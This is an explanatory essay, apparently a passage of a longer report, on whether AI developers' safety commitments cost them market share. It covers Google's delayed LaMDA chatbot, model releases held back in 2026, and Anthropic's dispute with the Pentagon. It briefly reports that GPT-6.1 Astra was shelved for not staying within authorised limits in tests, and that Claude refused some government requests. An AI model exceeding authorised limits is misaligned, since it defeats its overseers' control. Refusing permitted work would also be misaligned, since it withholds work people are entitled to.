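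Both companies also keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under laws such as the European Union's AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework can go further than the law requires. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document. Breaching the stricter, voluntary policy may therefore not violate the law that made frontier safety frameworks legally binding, though a state could still sue for deception, as California has done.

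### The ethics teams

Companies were cutting back their internal checks before most of these frameworks existed. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles and had already shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to seven. Microsoft was then hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products, but it was also cutting 10,000 jobs across the company, and it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. The Financial Times reported the same month that Twitch, Amazon's streaming service, had cut its ethical AI team and made its product teams responsible for problems such as bias.

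Neither Microsoft nor Amazon withdrew a published principle. But a firm can leave a promise unchanged while removing the people who would have noticed a breach, so comparing policy texts will miss some weakened commitments. However, both companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time, and a smaller team doesn't prove that a product became less safe.

### Who can stop a firm from changing its promises

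A company's legal structure could in principle protect its commitments from its own managers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can object and, because it elects most of the directors, could eventually replace a board that ignored it, but it cannot directly veto changes to the policy.

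The trust does have a veto over one important kind of decision. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world, but wants to go ahead partly because competitors would create most of that risk anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report that makes this case. The old policy required a pause in this situation. The new one requires the trust's approval in addition to the board's, so the added check depends on the trust's willingness to refuse.

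OpenAI's history suggests that even full legal control may not be enough to enforce a governance commitment. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. Almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. They had not publicly explained the dismissal in detail, so this wasn't a clean test of whether a board can put safety first. But it showed that a board can't easily overrule managers whose staff can take their skills to a competitor. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to side with growth.

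### Scale, capital and distribution

The other part of this view is that structural advantages decide who leads. The best-known economic argument for this comes from the economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). Training a frontier model is expensive, but serving each additional customer is relatively cheap, so the largest firms have the lowest average costs. One model can also do many jobs, which lets a firm spread the cost of training over several markets. Korinek and Vipra therefore saw a tendency towards market concentration, even though competition was fierce at the time.

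Suppose a model costs $6 billion to train and each customer costs $1,000 a year to serve. If the firm recovers the training cost in one year, its average cost per customer is

(training cost ÷ number of customers) + cost of serving one customer

Suppose two firms each have fixed costs of $6 billion and spend $1,000 to serve each customer. The average cost per customer is $1,600 for a firm with 10 million customers and $4,000 for a firm with 2 million. If the larger firm adds safeguards that raise the cost of serving each customer by 20 percent, its average cost rises to $1,800, still less than half that of its smaller rival. But if both firms had 10 million customers, the firm with the safeguards would have costs 12.5 percent higher than the other's, which could easily matter in a close contest. Scale may therefore decide which firms can compete at the frontier, and commitments may still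 affect the order among them.

The 2026 figures support the claim that capital and distribution decide who can enter the market better than the claim that they decide who leads it. Every leading developer has either a huge business of its own or access to a great deal of outside capital. Korinek and Vipra also worried about vertical integration, in which a supplier of computing or a distributor also sells its own models, because the supplier could favor itself. Google is in that position with Anthropic. Yet Google is far behind Anthropic among business customers on most measures, when it should be ahead if capital and distribution decided who leads.

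Korinek and Vipra's other concern was that the market could tip, with a small lead growing until one firm dominated. That hasn't happened in business AI, where customers moved spending back and forth between OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026. The most likely cause of future tipping is AI that speeds up AI research, since a leader could then use its best model to extend its lead. Most commitments barely affect a firm's chips, capital or distribution, but a limit on this kind of research would affect a possible cause of leadership.

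Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research into future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. If a developer produced a new generation every six months and could make no progress while it waited, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 8 percent and 90 days by about half. In practice, people and older models would keep working, so the cycle would lengthen by less. If only one firm accepted the longer wait, it might still fall behind after a few generations.

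Structural pressures also give firms reasons to weaken their commitments. Anthropic's cloud agreements alone cost it about $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks on average. A developer with costs that large will find it harder to keep an open-ended promise to stop than it would have in 2023.

### In defence of revision

Defenders of the companies reply that revising a commitment isn't the same as breaking it. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would detect a dangerous model or which safeguards would work. If GovAI is right about the incentives under Anthropic's old policy, the pause promise could have made the company less honest about its models without causing a pause. A risk report that the company must publish every three to six months may do more good than a threshold it never admits crossing.

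Anthropic's public safety goals provide a little evidence that softer promises can produce results. The company says it will grade itself on these goals, but that they are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at defeating its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, though it had been only moderately confident of success. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, so an outside check would make the evidence more convincing.

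Firms have also accepted some setbacks. In August OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and paused work on the model until that work could meet a higher security standard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the model had crossed the threshold. In September OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls a real competitive cost, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI says this while arguing for shared standards, so it has a reason to stress the cost.

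Anthropic gave up its promise to pause but later delayed its next model anyway. In November Amodei announced that the company had moved early training back by at least six weeks, to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. He presented this as voluntary. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue, which makes up for part of the delay. A firm can evidently act more cautiously than its written policy requires, so policy texts are an unreliable guide to how much restraint it will show.

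In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. While thezvi praises these promises, he thinks neither company has fully kept them. Real employee access would expose trade secrets, and it turned out to be expensive and annoying. If he is right, the companies weakened their promises in practice within about two months, without changing the wording.

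#### Conditional promises

The best argument for the clauses about rivals is that a conditional promise can achieve more than an unconditional one. In the two-firm example, a firm that promises to be careful whatever happens gives its rival a reason to hurry, because the rival then earns 55 instead of 40, while the careful firm earns 20. If the firm instead promises to be careful only as long as its rival is, hurrying earns the rival only 35, because both firms hurry. The rival still earns 40 by being careful, so it chooses caution, which makes both firms safer without either falling behind.

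This works only if the firms can see what each other is doing. A rival that hurries in secret earns at a rate of 55 until the other firm notices and 35 afterwards. If it can hide for a fraction *f* of the time, it earns

55*f* + 35(1 − *f*) = 35 + 20*f*

which is more than 40 when *f* is above a quarter. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Evaluators inside the companies could help, which makes any weakening of their access more serious.

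Under its version, Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only when it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. If another developer made the same promise, each could wait for proof that the other was careful, and neither would have to go first. A developer could avoid this problem by promising to be careful until a rival was shown to be careless. OpenAI's clause is closer to that, since OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place until a competitor's release gives it a reason to relax them.

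### What a missing penalty would show

If firms rewrite the commitments that would lose them the most market share, those that survive will mostly be ones that have little effect on it. For example, suppose a firm has ten commitments. Keeping the first would lose it 1 point of market share, the second 2 points, and so on up to 10. The firm drops any that would lose it more than 3 points. An outsider who studies the remaining three will find an average loss of 2 points, and may conclude that commitments barely affect market share, although the average for all ten was 5.5. So even if no firm has ever lost its lead through a commitment, a firm that kept a demanding one might still lose ground.

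A firm that drops a promise for competitive reasons also reveals that it expected the promise to hurt its competitive position. Anthropic says it abandoned its unconditional promise to pause because it feared that less careful developers would set the pace. This is evidence that informed people at a leading developer thought restraint would put it at a disadvantage, but they may have been wrong, and a company that wants more freedom has an interest in overstating the danger. Some changes may have little to do with competition. Google's removal of its weapons pledge, for example, could reflect a change in what its leaders thought was right as well as a wish for contracts.

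The third view can also become impossible to refute if its supporters assume that a firm that kept a promise must have lost little by doing so. A fair test needs an estimate of the loss that doesn't depend on what the firm did next, such as the value of a contract it refused or the length of a delay while a rival was selling. If a firm kept its promise after such a loss was clear, commitments don't always bend. If it then held its market position, the loss also did less damage than people who think commitments make firms lose their lead would predict.

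## Does holding back a product lose the market?

People who think firms lose their lead by showing restraint most often cite Google. Google built a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT, kept it from the public, and then had to catch up. Public release dates establish the length of the delay, but it is harder to determine why Google waited and what would have happened if it hadn't.

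### LaMDA and its builders

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project and called it Meena. Google first described it publicly in early 2020 (9to5Google, 2023). His team wanted to let some outsiders try it, as OpenAI had done with its early model GPT-2, but Google's leaders refused, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said the leaders refused because Meena fell short of the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and had not been released more widely for various reasons.

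Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer (the model design behind ChatGPT), joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. He and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access and to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. They later asked for a public demo. The Assistant team ran some experiments, but executives would not approve anything more. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of two conversations in which LaMDA answered as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. He asked Shazeer and De Freitas to stay at Google but would not promise a release. They left late that year and founded Character, which released its own chatbots in 2022.

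Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that the chatbot was sentient. He says the company dropped the plan because his claim was causing controversy inside Google. Google later fired him, so he is not a neutral source. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that in August 2022 Google let some users try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only in structured scenarios.

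### The code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. At a staff meeting in December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Dean added that bias, toxicity and safety mattered especially in search products, and that models like ChatGPT make things up when they are unsure.

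Google's priorities changed within weeks. Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that month that management had declared a "code red" and moved staff from several departments, including research and Trust and Safety, to work on new AI products. A later Times report, carried by Deccan Herald, attributes the code red to Pichai. He later said he wasn't the one who used the phrase, but he did not deny that the code red happened (Fortune, 2023). The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned to review the company's plans, which now included more than 20 new products.

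Google also lowered its standards for release. In a slide presentation that the Times reviewed, Google kept accuracy and safety as priorities for chatbot search, but for other products it would try to curb hateful, dangerous and false output rather than prevent it. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, reports that Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. Child safety still required 100 percent, but Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness.

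The first product of this effort was Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Employees who tested it reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and answers on scuba diving that could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023, nearly 7,000 people at Google saw an internal request not to launch it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails. Google then opened Bard to the public as an "experiment".

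By then, Bard had embarrassed the company in an advertisement, where it credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken them in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9 percent on February 8, and the company lost $100 billion in market value, according to Coulter and Bensinger in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*.

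The $100 billion that Alphabet lost in market value is a poor measure of the harm done by Google's caution, though it is often treated as one. Investors were reacting to a factual error, to a presentation that didn't explain when chatbot features would reach Google's search engine, and to Microsoft's launch of a new Bing the day before. One analyst blamed Google both for having "fallen asleep" for years and for then rushing. Some of the loss therefore came from haste. Microsoft's shares rose by about 3 percent on the day Alphabet's fell, although its preview also contained errors and it soon had to limit its chatbot after users reported disturbing conversations.

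### Why Google waited

Google's delay is evidence about governance commitments if its principles caused the delay, but a company with no such principles might have waited just as long to protect its advertising business or avoid looking foolish.

The best evidence that Google held back on principle is an interview that Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, gave four weeks before ChatGPT appeared. O'Brien (2023), in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, quotes him as saying that letting people produce material in bulk without controls would not be responsible at that stage. Google had not yet lost anything to ChatGPT, so he was not excusing a loss. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* also suggests that Google may simply have been following its principles.

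However, Google accepted lower standards within weeks of ChatGPT's release, although its models had not become any less biased. A defender could reply that once anyone can use ChatGPT, Google prevents much less harm by withholding a similar chatbot. OpenAI's later clause about rivals rests on the same reasoning. But if that defence is right, Google's commitment always depended on what its competitors did.

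Google may have held back its chatbot to protect its advertising business, which brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told Grant and Metz that someone who gets a perfect answer has no reason to click on an ad. This would explain why Google didn't want a chatbot to replace its search page, but not why it refused to let a few outside researchers use Meena. Awadallah was running a start-up that built similar technology, so he had an interest in describing Google as trapped. But the Journal's sources, who included current and former employees, also said that executives worried about the search business.

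Fear of embarrassment fits the evidence best. Pichai and Dean told their staff it was a reason, and Brin said three years later that Google had been "too scared" to bring chatbots to people because they "say dumb things" (Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*). It also explains the timing. Just after ChatGPT's launch, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* predicted that ChatGPT would make a release easier for Google by drawing criticism that would otherwise have fallen on it and by teaching people to treat chatbots sceptically. The motives overlap, since bad advice on scuba diving can both injure a user and embarrass the company.

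Pichai has since said that Google held back because the product wasn't good enough. In October 2025 he credited OpenAI with going first and said Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway, NDTV reported. In April 2026 he said LaMDA had needed more training on human feedback, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). His account deserves some suspicion, since waiting for quality sounds better than being beaten. But the novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a writing assistant built on LaMDA before ChatGPT came out, told O'Brien it was of little use to him.

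Brin also says that Google underinvested for years and didn't take its own Transformer research seriously enough. Google's AI principles didn't require it to buy fewer chips, so some of its lag would have existed even if it had released every chatbot it built.

### How much of Google's loss lasted

How much the delay hurt Google depends on how a public LaMDA would have done in 2021 or 2022. Lemoine told TheWrap that it would "smoke ChatGPT". Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, was a partial test of this prediction, and the prediction failed. Reviews were tepid, and Pichai compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars, according to News Sniffer's *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*. An earlier release would have faced weaker competition, though, and Google could have used the feedback to improve it.

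Google's worst fears for its existing business did not come true. In April 2023 Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing on its phones, which put at risk a contract worth $3 billion a year, about 1 percent of Alphabet's 2022 revenue. TheWrap put Google's value at $1.2 trillion in late 2022, and Brin's interviewer at Stanford put it at $4 trillion in December 2025. Market value reflects much besides chatbots, but Google evidently had time to recover. Brin credits its continued work on chips, data centres and research.

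Google's loss among chatbot users has lasted longer. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, Gemini, as Bard is now called, has 591 million monthly users to ChatGPT's 1.4 billion, even though Google can promote it through Android and its search engine. How much of this gap comes from the delay depends on how well LaMDA would have done if Google had released it earlier. If it would have flopped, the delay lost Google no users. If it would have split the two companies' present audience equally, the delay lost Google about 400 million users, and if it would have taken ChatGPT's place, about 800 million. These figures are rough and ignore people who use both products. The middle one seems most plausible, because Google had the distribution to build a large audience early but, judging by Bard, not the better product.

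The delay explains much less of Google's weakness among businesses. Anthropic also released its first chatbot after ChatGPT, without an advertising business or a phone operating system to promote it, and it now leads both Google and OpenAI in paying business customers. If a late start were decisive among businesses, Anthropic should have been hurt at least as much as Google.

### Meta's Galactica

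Meta made the opposite choice and released a public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific research, in November 2022. Axios reported that Meta took the demo down after three days of fierce criticism from scholars, who said it generated unreliable information. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month. ChatGPT also stated falsehoods confidently, but OpenAI kept it online and attracted millions of users.

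Galactica was a free research demo, so Meta lost no revenue and few established users by withdrawing it. Meta may have lost a chance to learn from public use, but a model that scholars already distrusted as a scientific tool was unlikely to become a mass-market chatbot. Galactica is relevant mainly because Meta released it before OpenAI released ChatGPT and gained no lasting advantage from being earlier.

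Meta also seems to have withdrawn Galactica because of criticism, not because a published commitment required it. Like Google, it had a reputation to protect. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed ChatGPT as "nothing revolutionary". He may have been right about the technology, but a company can lose users to a product with no technical breakthrough.

### Research on first movers

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) is the standard account of why being first can help. The advantages it describes are much the same as the ones Askell and colleagues list: a technological lead, control of scarce resources, and customers who find it hard to switch. But later firms can wait until it is clearer what customers want, and can take advantage of changes in technology. They may also benefit when established firms respond slowly because a new product would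 reduce sales of an old one.

Google had some of the disadvantages of a pioneer without the advantage of selling first. It published the Transformer research, which OpenAI used, and its advertising business gave it a reason to hesitate. Once ChatGPT had shown that people wanted a chatbot despite its errors, Google could follow OpenAI with less uncertainty.

In *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis measured how market pioneers fare. Earlier studies had put the average pioneer's market share at around 30 percent, but they relied on surveys of surviving businesses, many of which described themselves as pioneers. This method leaves out pioneers that failed. Suppose ten firms each pioneer a market, and five fail while the other five each end up with 20 percent of their market. The average share in a survey of the survivors would be 20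 percent, but the average for all ten is 10 percent.

Golder and Tellis used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed, that pioneers' average market share was 10 percent, and that pioneers still led in only 11 percent of categories. Firms that led during a market's early growth did much better. Only 8 percent of these early leaders had failed, their average share was 28 percent, and they still led in 53 percent of categories. On average, they had entered 13 years after the pioneer.

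ChatGPT was an early leader by this classification, not a pioneer, because Character's chatbots and Galactica had reached the public before it. The research therefore supports the idea that ChatGPT's large early audience gave it a lasting advantage, but not that any firm would have gained the same advantage by releasing a chatbot first. Most of the categories were ordinary consumer goods, which change far more slowly than AI, so the 13-year gap can't be used to estimate how long an AI developer can wait. The study also doesn't show that early leadership caused later success, since a firm with a better product would tend to have both.

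#### Habit and switching costs

Switching from ChatGPT to Gemini is free and takes a minute. Habit still seems to matter, because most people have little reason to compare chatbots every month, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations becomes more useful over time. ChatGPT's large lead over Gemini, despite Google's advantages in distribution, is consistent with many people staying with the first chatbot they liked, but it could also reflect a better product or a more famous name.

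Habit matters less when a company's software uses a model through a programming interface, which sends requests to the supplier's model and returns its answers. To switch, programmers redirect the requests to another supplier, then adjust their prompts and repeat their tests. That can be a lot of work for a complicated system, but the company has a financial reason to do it, and many companies already have accounts with two suppliers. Spending moved between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which suggests that the work is usually modest. GitHub Copilot also lost an early lead among programmers.

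A delay may therefore do more lasting damage in a consumer market than in a business one, even though business revenue reacts faster.

### Models held back in 2026

The delays of 2026 were much shorter than LaMDA's, and the developers gave more specific reasons for them.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. On June 9 it published the safety documentation for its next models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If Fable 5 counts as Mythos Preview's replacement for ordinary customers, they waited about two months for a model of that generation. Meanwhile, Meta released Muse Spark in April, and METR was assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by June. Anthropic still passed OpenAI in April in the number of American businesses paying for its products, and its revenue more than doubled in the second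 quarter. It had other models to sell and might have grown even faster with Mythos Preview on general sale, but the restriction didn't make it lose its lead.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra was shorter still. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. It also paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. On September 3 it began releasing Astra to a limited group of organisations and planned to widen access over the following days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. During the delay, xAI released Grok 4.6 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1.

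Astra won business quickly despite the delay of a few weeks. In the week of September 7, OpenRouter recorded more spending on OpenAI than on Anthropic for the first time in more than two years. OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter, which included the pause, rose by almost 50 percent. The delay evidently did not stop customers from trying a model they wanted, though OpenAI would presumably have earned some of that money sooner without the delay.

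OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best candidate for a short delay that hurt the developer. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October. In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days earlier, and Google announced Argon, with restricted access at first, on September 30. OpenAI's annualised revenue then barely changed through November, and the company fell well short of its projections for the quarter.

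The missing model could explain some of that shortfall, but other factors could too. OpenAI's average price per token fell sharply in the weeks to late October, and it released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra that month. Growth was also weak across the market. In Ramp's data for October, token spending rose slightly faster at OpenAI than at Anthropic, which had a new flagship model on sale. OpenAI's paid adoption share was the same in October as in September, so if the decision hurt its sales to businesses that month, the company lost spending rather than customers.

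Meta's delay of a Muse model is the hardest case to assess. In September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attributed it to safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He mentioned it while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so the delay helped his argument that companies can restrain themselves. Only Meta knows when it would otherwise have released the model, so outsiders can't reliably measure the delay. Rivals' major releases around that time included Astra and Opus 5.5. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising on its social networks, so even a long delay might barely affect that revenue, and the case is weak evidence about companies that depend on selling models.

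### Short and long delays

The cost of a delay depends on whether customers still buy the product once it is released. Suppose a new model would add $2 billion a quarter to a firm's sales, and the firm releases it half a quarter late. If everyone who wants the model still buys it on release, the firm loses $1 billion once. If a tenth of those buyers have switched permanently to a rival, the firm also loses $0.2 billion in every later quarter, which adds up to another $1 billion after five quarters.

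The 2026 cases suggest that few business customers settle permanently on one developer within a few weeks. Anthropic grew while it restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI regained spending as soon as it released Astra. Developers replace their models every few months, so a customer who chooses a rival's model in August has a reason to reconsider by November. A developer that delays a release for less than this cycle probably loses some revenue but keeps its place in the market.

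These cases may make delay look less harmful than it usually is. Each company chose how long to wait and had other products to sell. A start-up with one model, or a developer that had already fallen behind, might lose customers it could not win back. OpenAI and Anthropic could also still use the withheld models themselves, at least to some extent, so their research may not have been delayed as much as their sales.

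There is much less evidence about long delays. Google kept its chatbot from the general public for about three years after it described Meena, and it still trails ChatGPT among users. That is one case, and underinvestment, a weak first product and fear of embarrassment all contributed to it. No leading developer in 2026 kept a finished model from paying customers for a year while its rivals sold better ones. If one did, it would probably lose a lot of business revenue, because the low switching costs that let customers return after a short delay would also make it easy to leave during a long one.

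The state of the market also matters. The gap between ChatGPT's release and Bard's was about four months, roughly twice as long as Anthropic's ordinary customers waited for a model of Mythos Preview's generation. In those four months millions of people were choosing their first chatbot, whereas by 2026 most customers already had a supplier and could wait for its next model. A short delay is therefore most dangerous when a new kind of product is just becoming popular, and firms may not recognise that moment until it has passed.

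## Does refusing military work and other uses lose business?

A developer that delays a product can still sell it later, but when it refuses a contract, the customer usually buys from someone else. The two best-documented refusals in AI concern the American military. Google gave up a Pentagon project in 2018 and published a list of uses it would not pursue. Anthropic refused to allow two military uses in 2026, and the government responded by trying to bar it from all federal work.

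### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's part in it, and some resigned. Google then announced that it would let its contract lapse in 2019.

Google also published its AI principles, which said it would not build weapons, technology likely to cause overall harm, surveillance that violates international norms, or technology whose purpose breaches international law or human rights. The business ethics speaker Chuck Gallagher describes the principles as Google's answer to its own staff. If so, they may have prevented some resignations, which would be a commercial benefit. The principles did not rule out all military work, and Google said it would keep working with the armed forces on things like cybersecurity, training, and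 search and rescue.

Google gave up little immediate revenue when it refused to continue working on Maven in 2018. Its contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, though leaked emails suggested that managers hoped for as much as $250 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. Palantir, which became Maven's main software supplier, later won contracts for it with a combined ceiling of about $1.3 billion. Actual spending may be lower, and Palantir's software does far more than label drone footage. Still, an estimate of the lost business based on Google's existing contract would have missed most of the work that followed.

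### JEDI and Google's cloud share

In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon contract to buy cloud computing from a single supplier for up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. It is hard to blame the principles for the loss, because Google would probably have lost without those certifications anyway.

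Suppose Google had a one in ten chance of winning. JEDI was worth at most $1 billion a year, so by withdrawing Google gave up at most an expected $100 million a year. Businesses and governments were then spending roughly $100 billion a year on cloud infrastructure, so the withdrawal lowered Google's expected market share by at most about 0.1 percentage points. If Google had been certain to win, the loss would have been at most about one percentage point.

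Google's share of the cloud market still rose, from about 7 percent in late 2018 to 11 percent in late 2022 and 13 percent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Amazon, which competed for JEDI and never renounced military work, slipped from about a third of the market to 30 percent. Google was therefore able to refuse this contract and still gain on the market leader. The figures don't show that its principles helped, because prices, products and sales staff also affect market share and would hide an effect of a tenth of a point.

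No company earned much revenue from JEDI. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, Amazon sued, a judge halted the work, and the Pentagon cancelled the project in 2021. In December 2022, the Pentagon split a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

### Google's return to defence work

Google rejoined the Pentagon's main cloud suppliers while its pledge against weapons was still in force. In February 2025 it removed the pledge and the rest of its list of refused uses. In a blog post co-signed by the head of Google DeepMind, it cited global competition in AI and a more complicated geopolitical situation, and argued that democracies should lead AI development. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

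Gallagher concludes that competition led Google to abandon its 2018 promise. That fits Google's own explanation, but the pledge seems to have done little to restrict its military sales by then, because Google had returned to defence computing more than two years earlier. Removing the list of uses it had ruled out freed it to sell specifically for weapons and surveillance. We therefore can't learn from this case how much a firm would lose by refusing such work for decades, as the original wording implied Google would.

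### Anthropic's two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones even before their dispute. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

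That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a similar clause in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address. He said military decisions belonged to the government, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

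The government argued that Congress, the courts and elected leaders set the limits on the armed forces, and that a supplier should not add its own. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece sympathetic to the Pentagon, makes the practical argument that a commander needs to know the software will carry out a lawful task when asked. Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted descriptions of violence. Officials were also troubled when an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told them Anthropic had no objection to that use.

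Both positions are reasonable views about what the Pentagon should buy, since a customer may want a tool without conditions and a supplier may decline to sell one. The harder question was what the government could do to a supplier that declined.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label normally used for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department, NASA and others began cutting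 off access within days.

### The court rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. Anthropic won the first case on August 27 and lost the second on September 25.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation |
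| Whether the supplier needs a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused its contract terms |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin's ruling also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand. She relied heavily on the government's own behaviour. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security a few days before calling it a threat. On March 4, two days after writing the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Anthropic also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon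 has installed it.

The appeals court majority thought the other law required much less. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought that because Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, the Pentagon could reasonably fear a future version would refuse work the department considered authorised. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges counted Claude's past refusals against Anthropic even though the company had since fixed the problems. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

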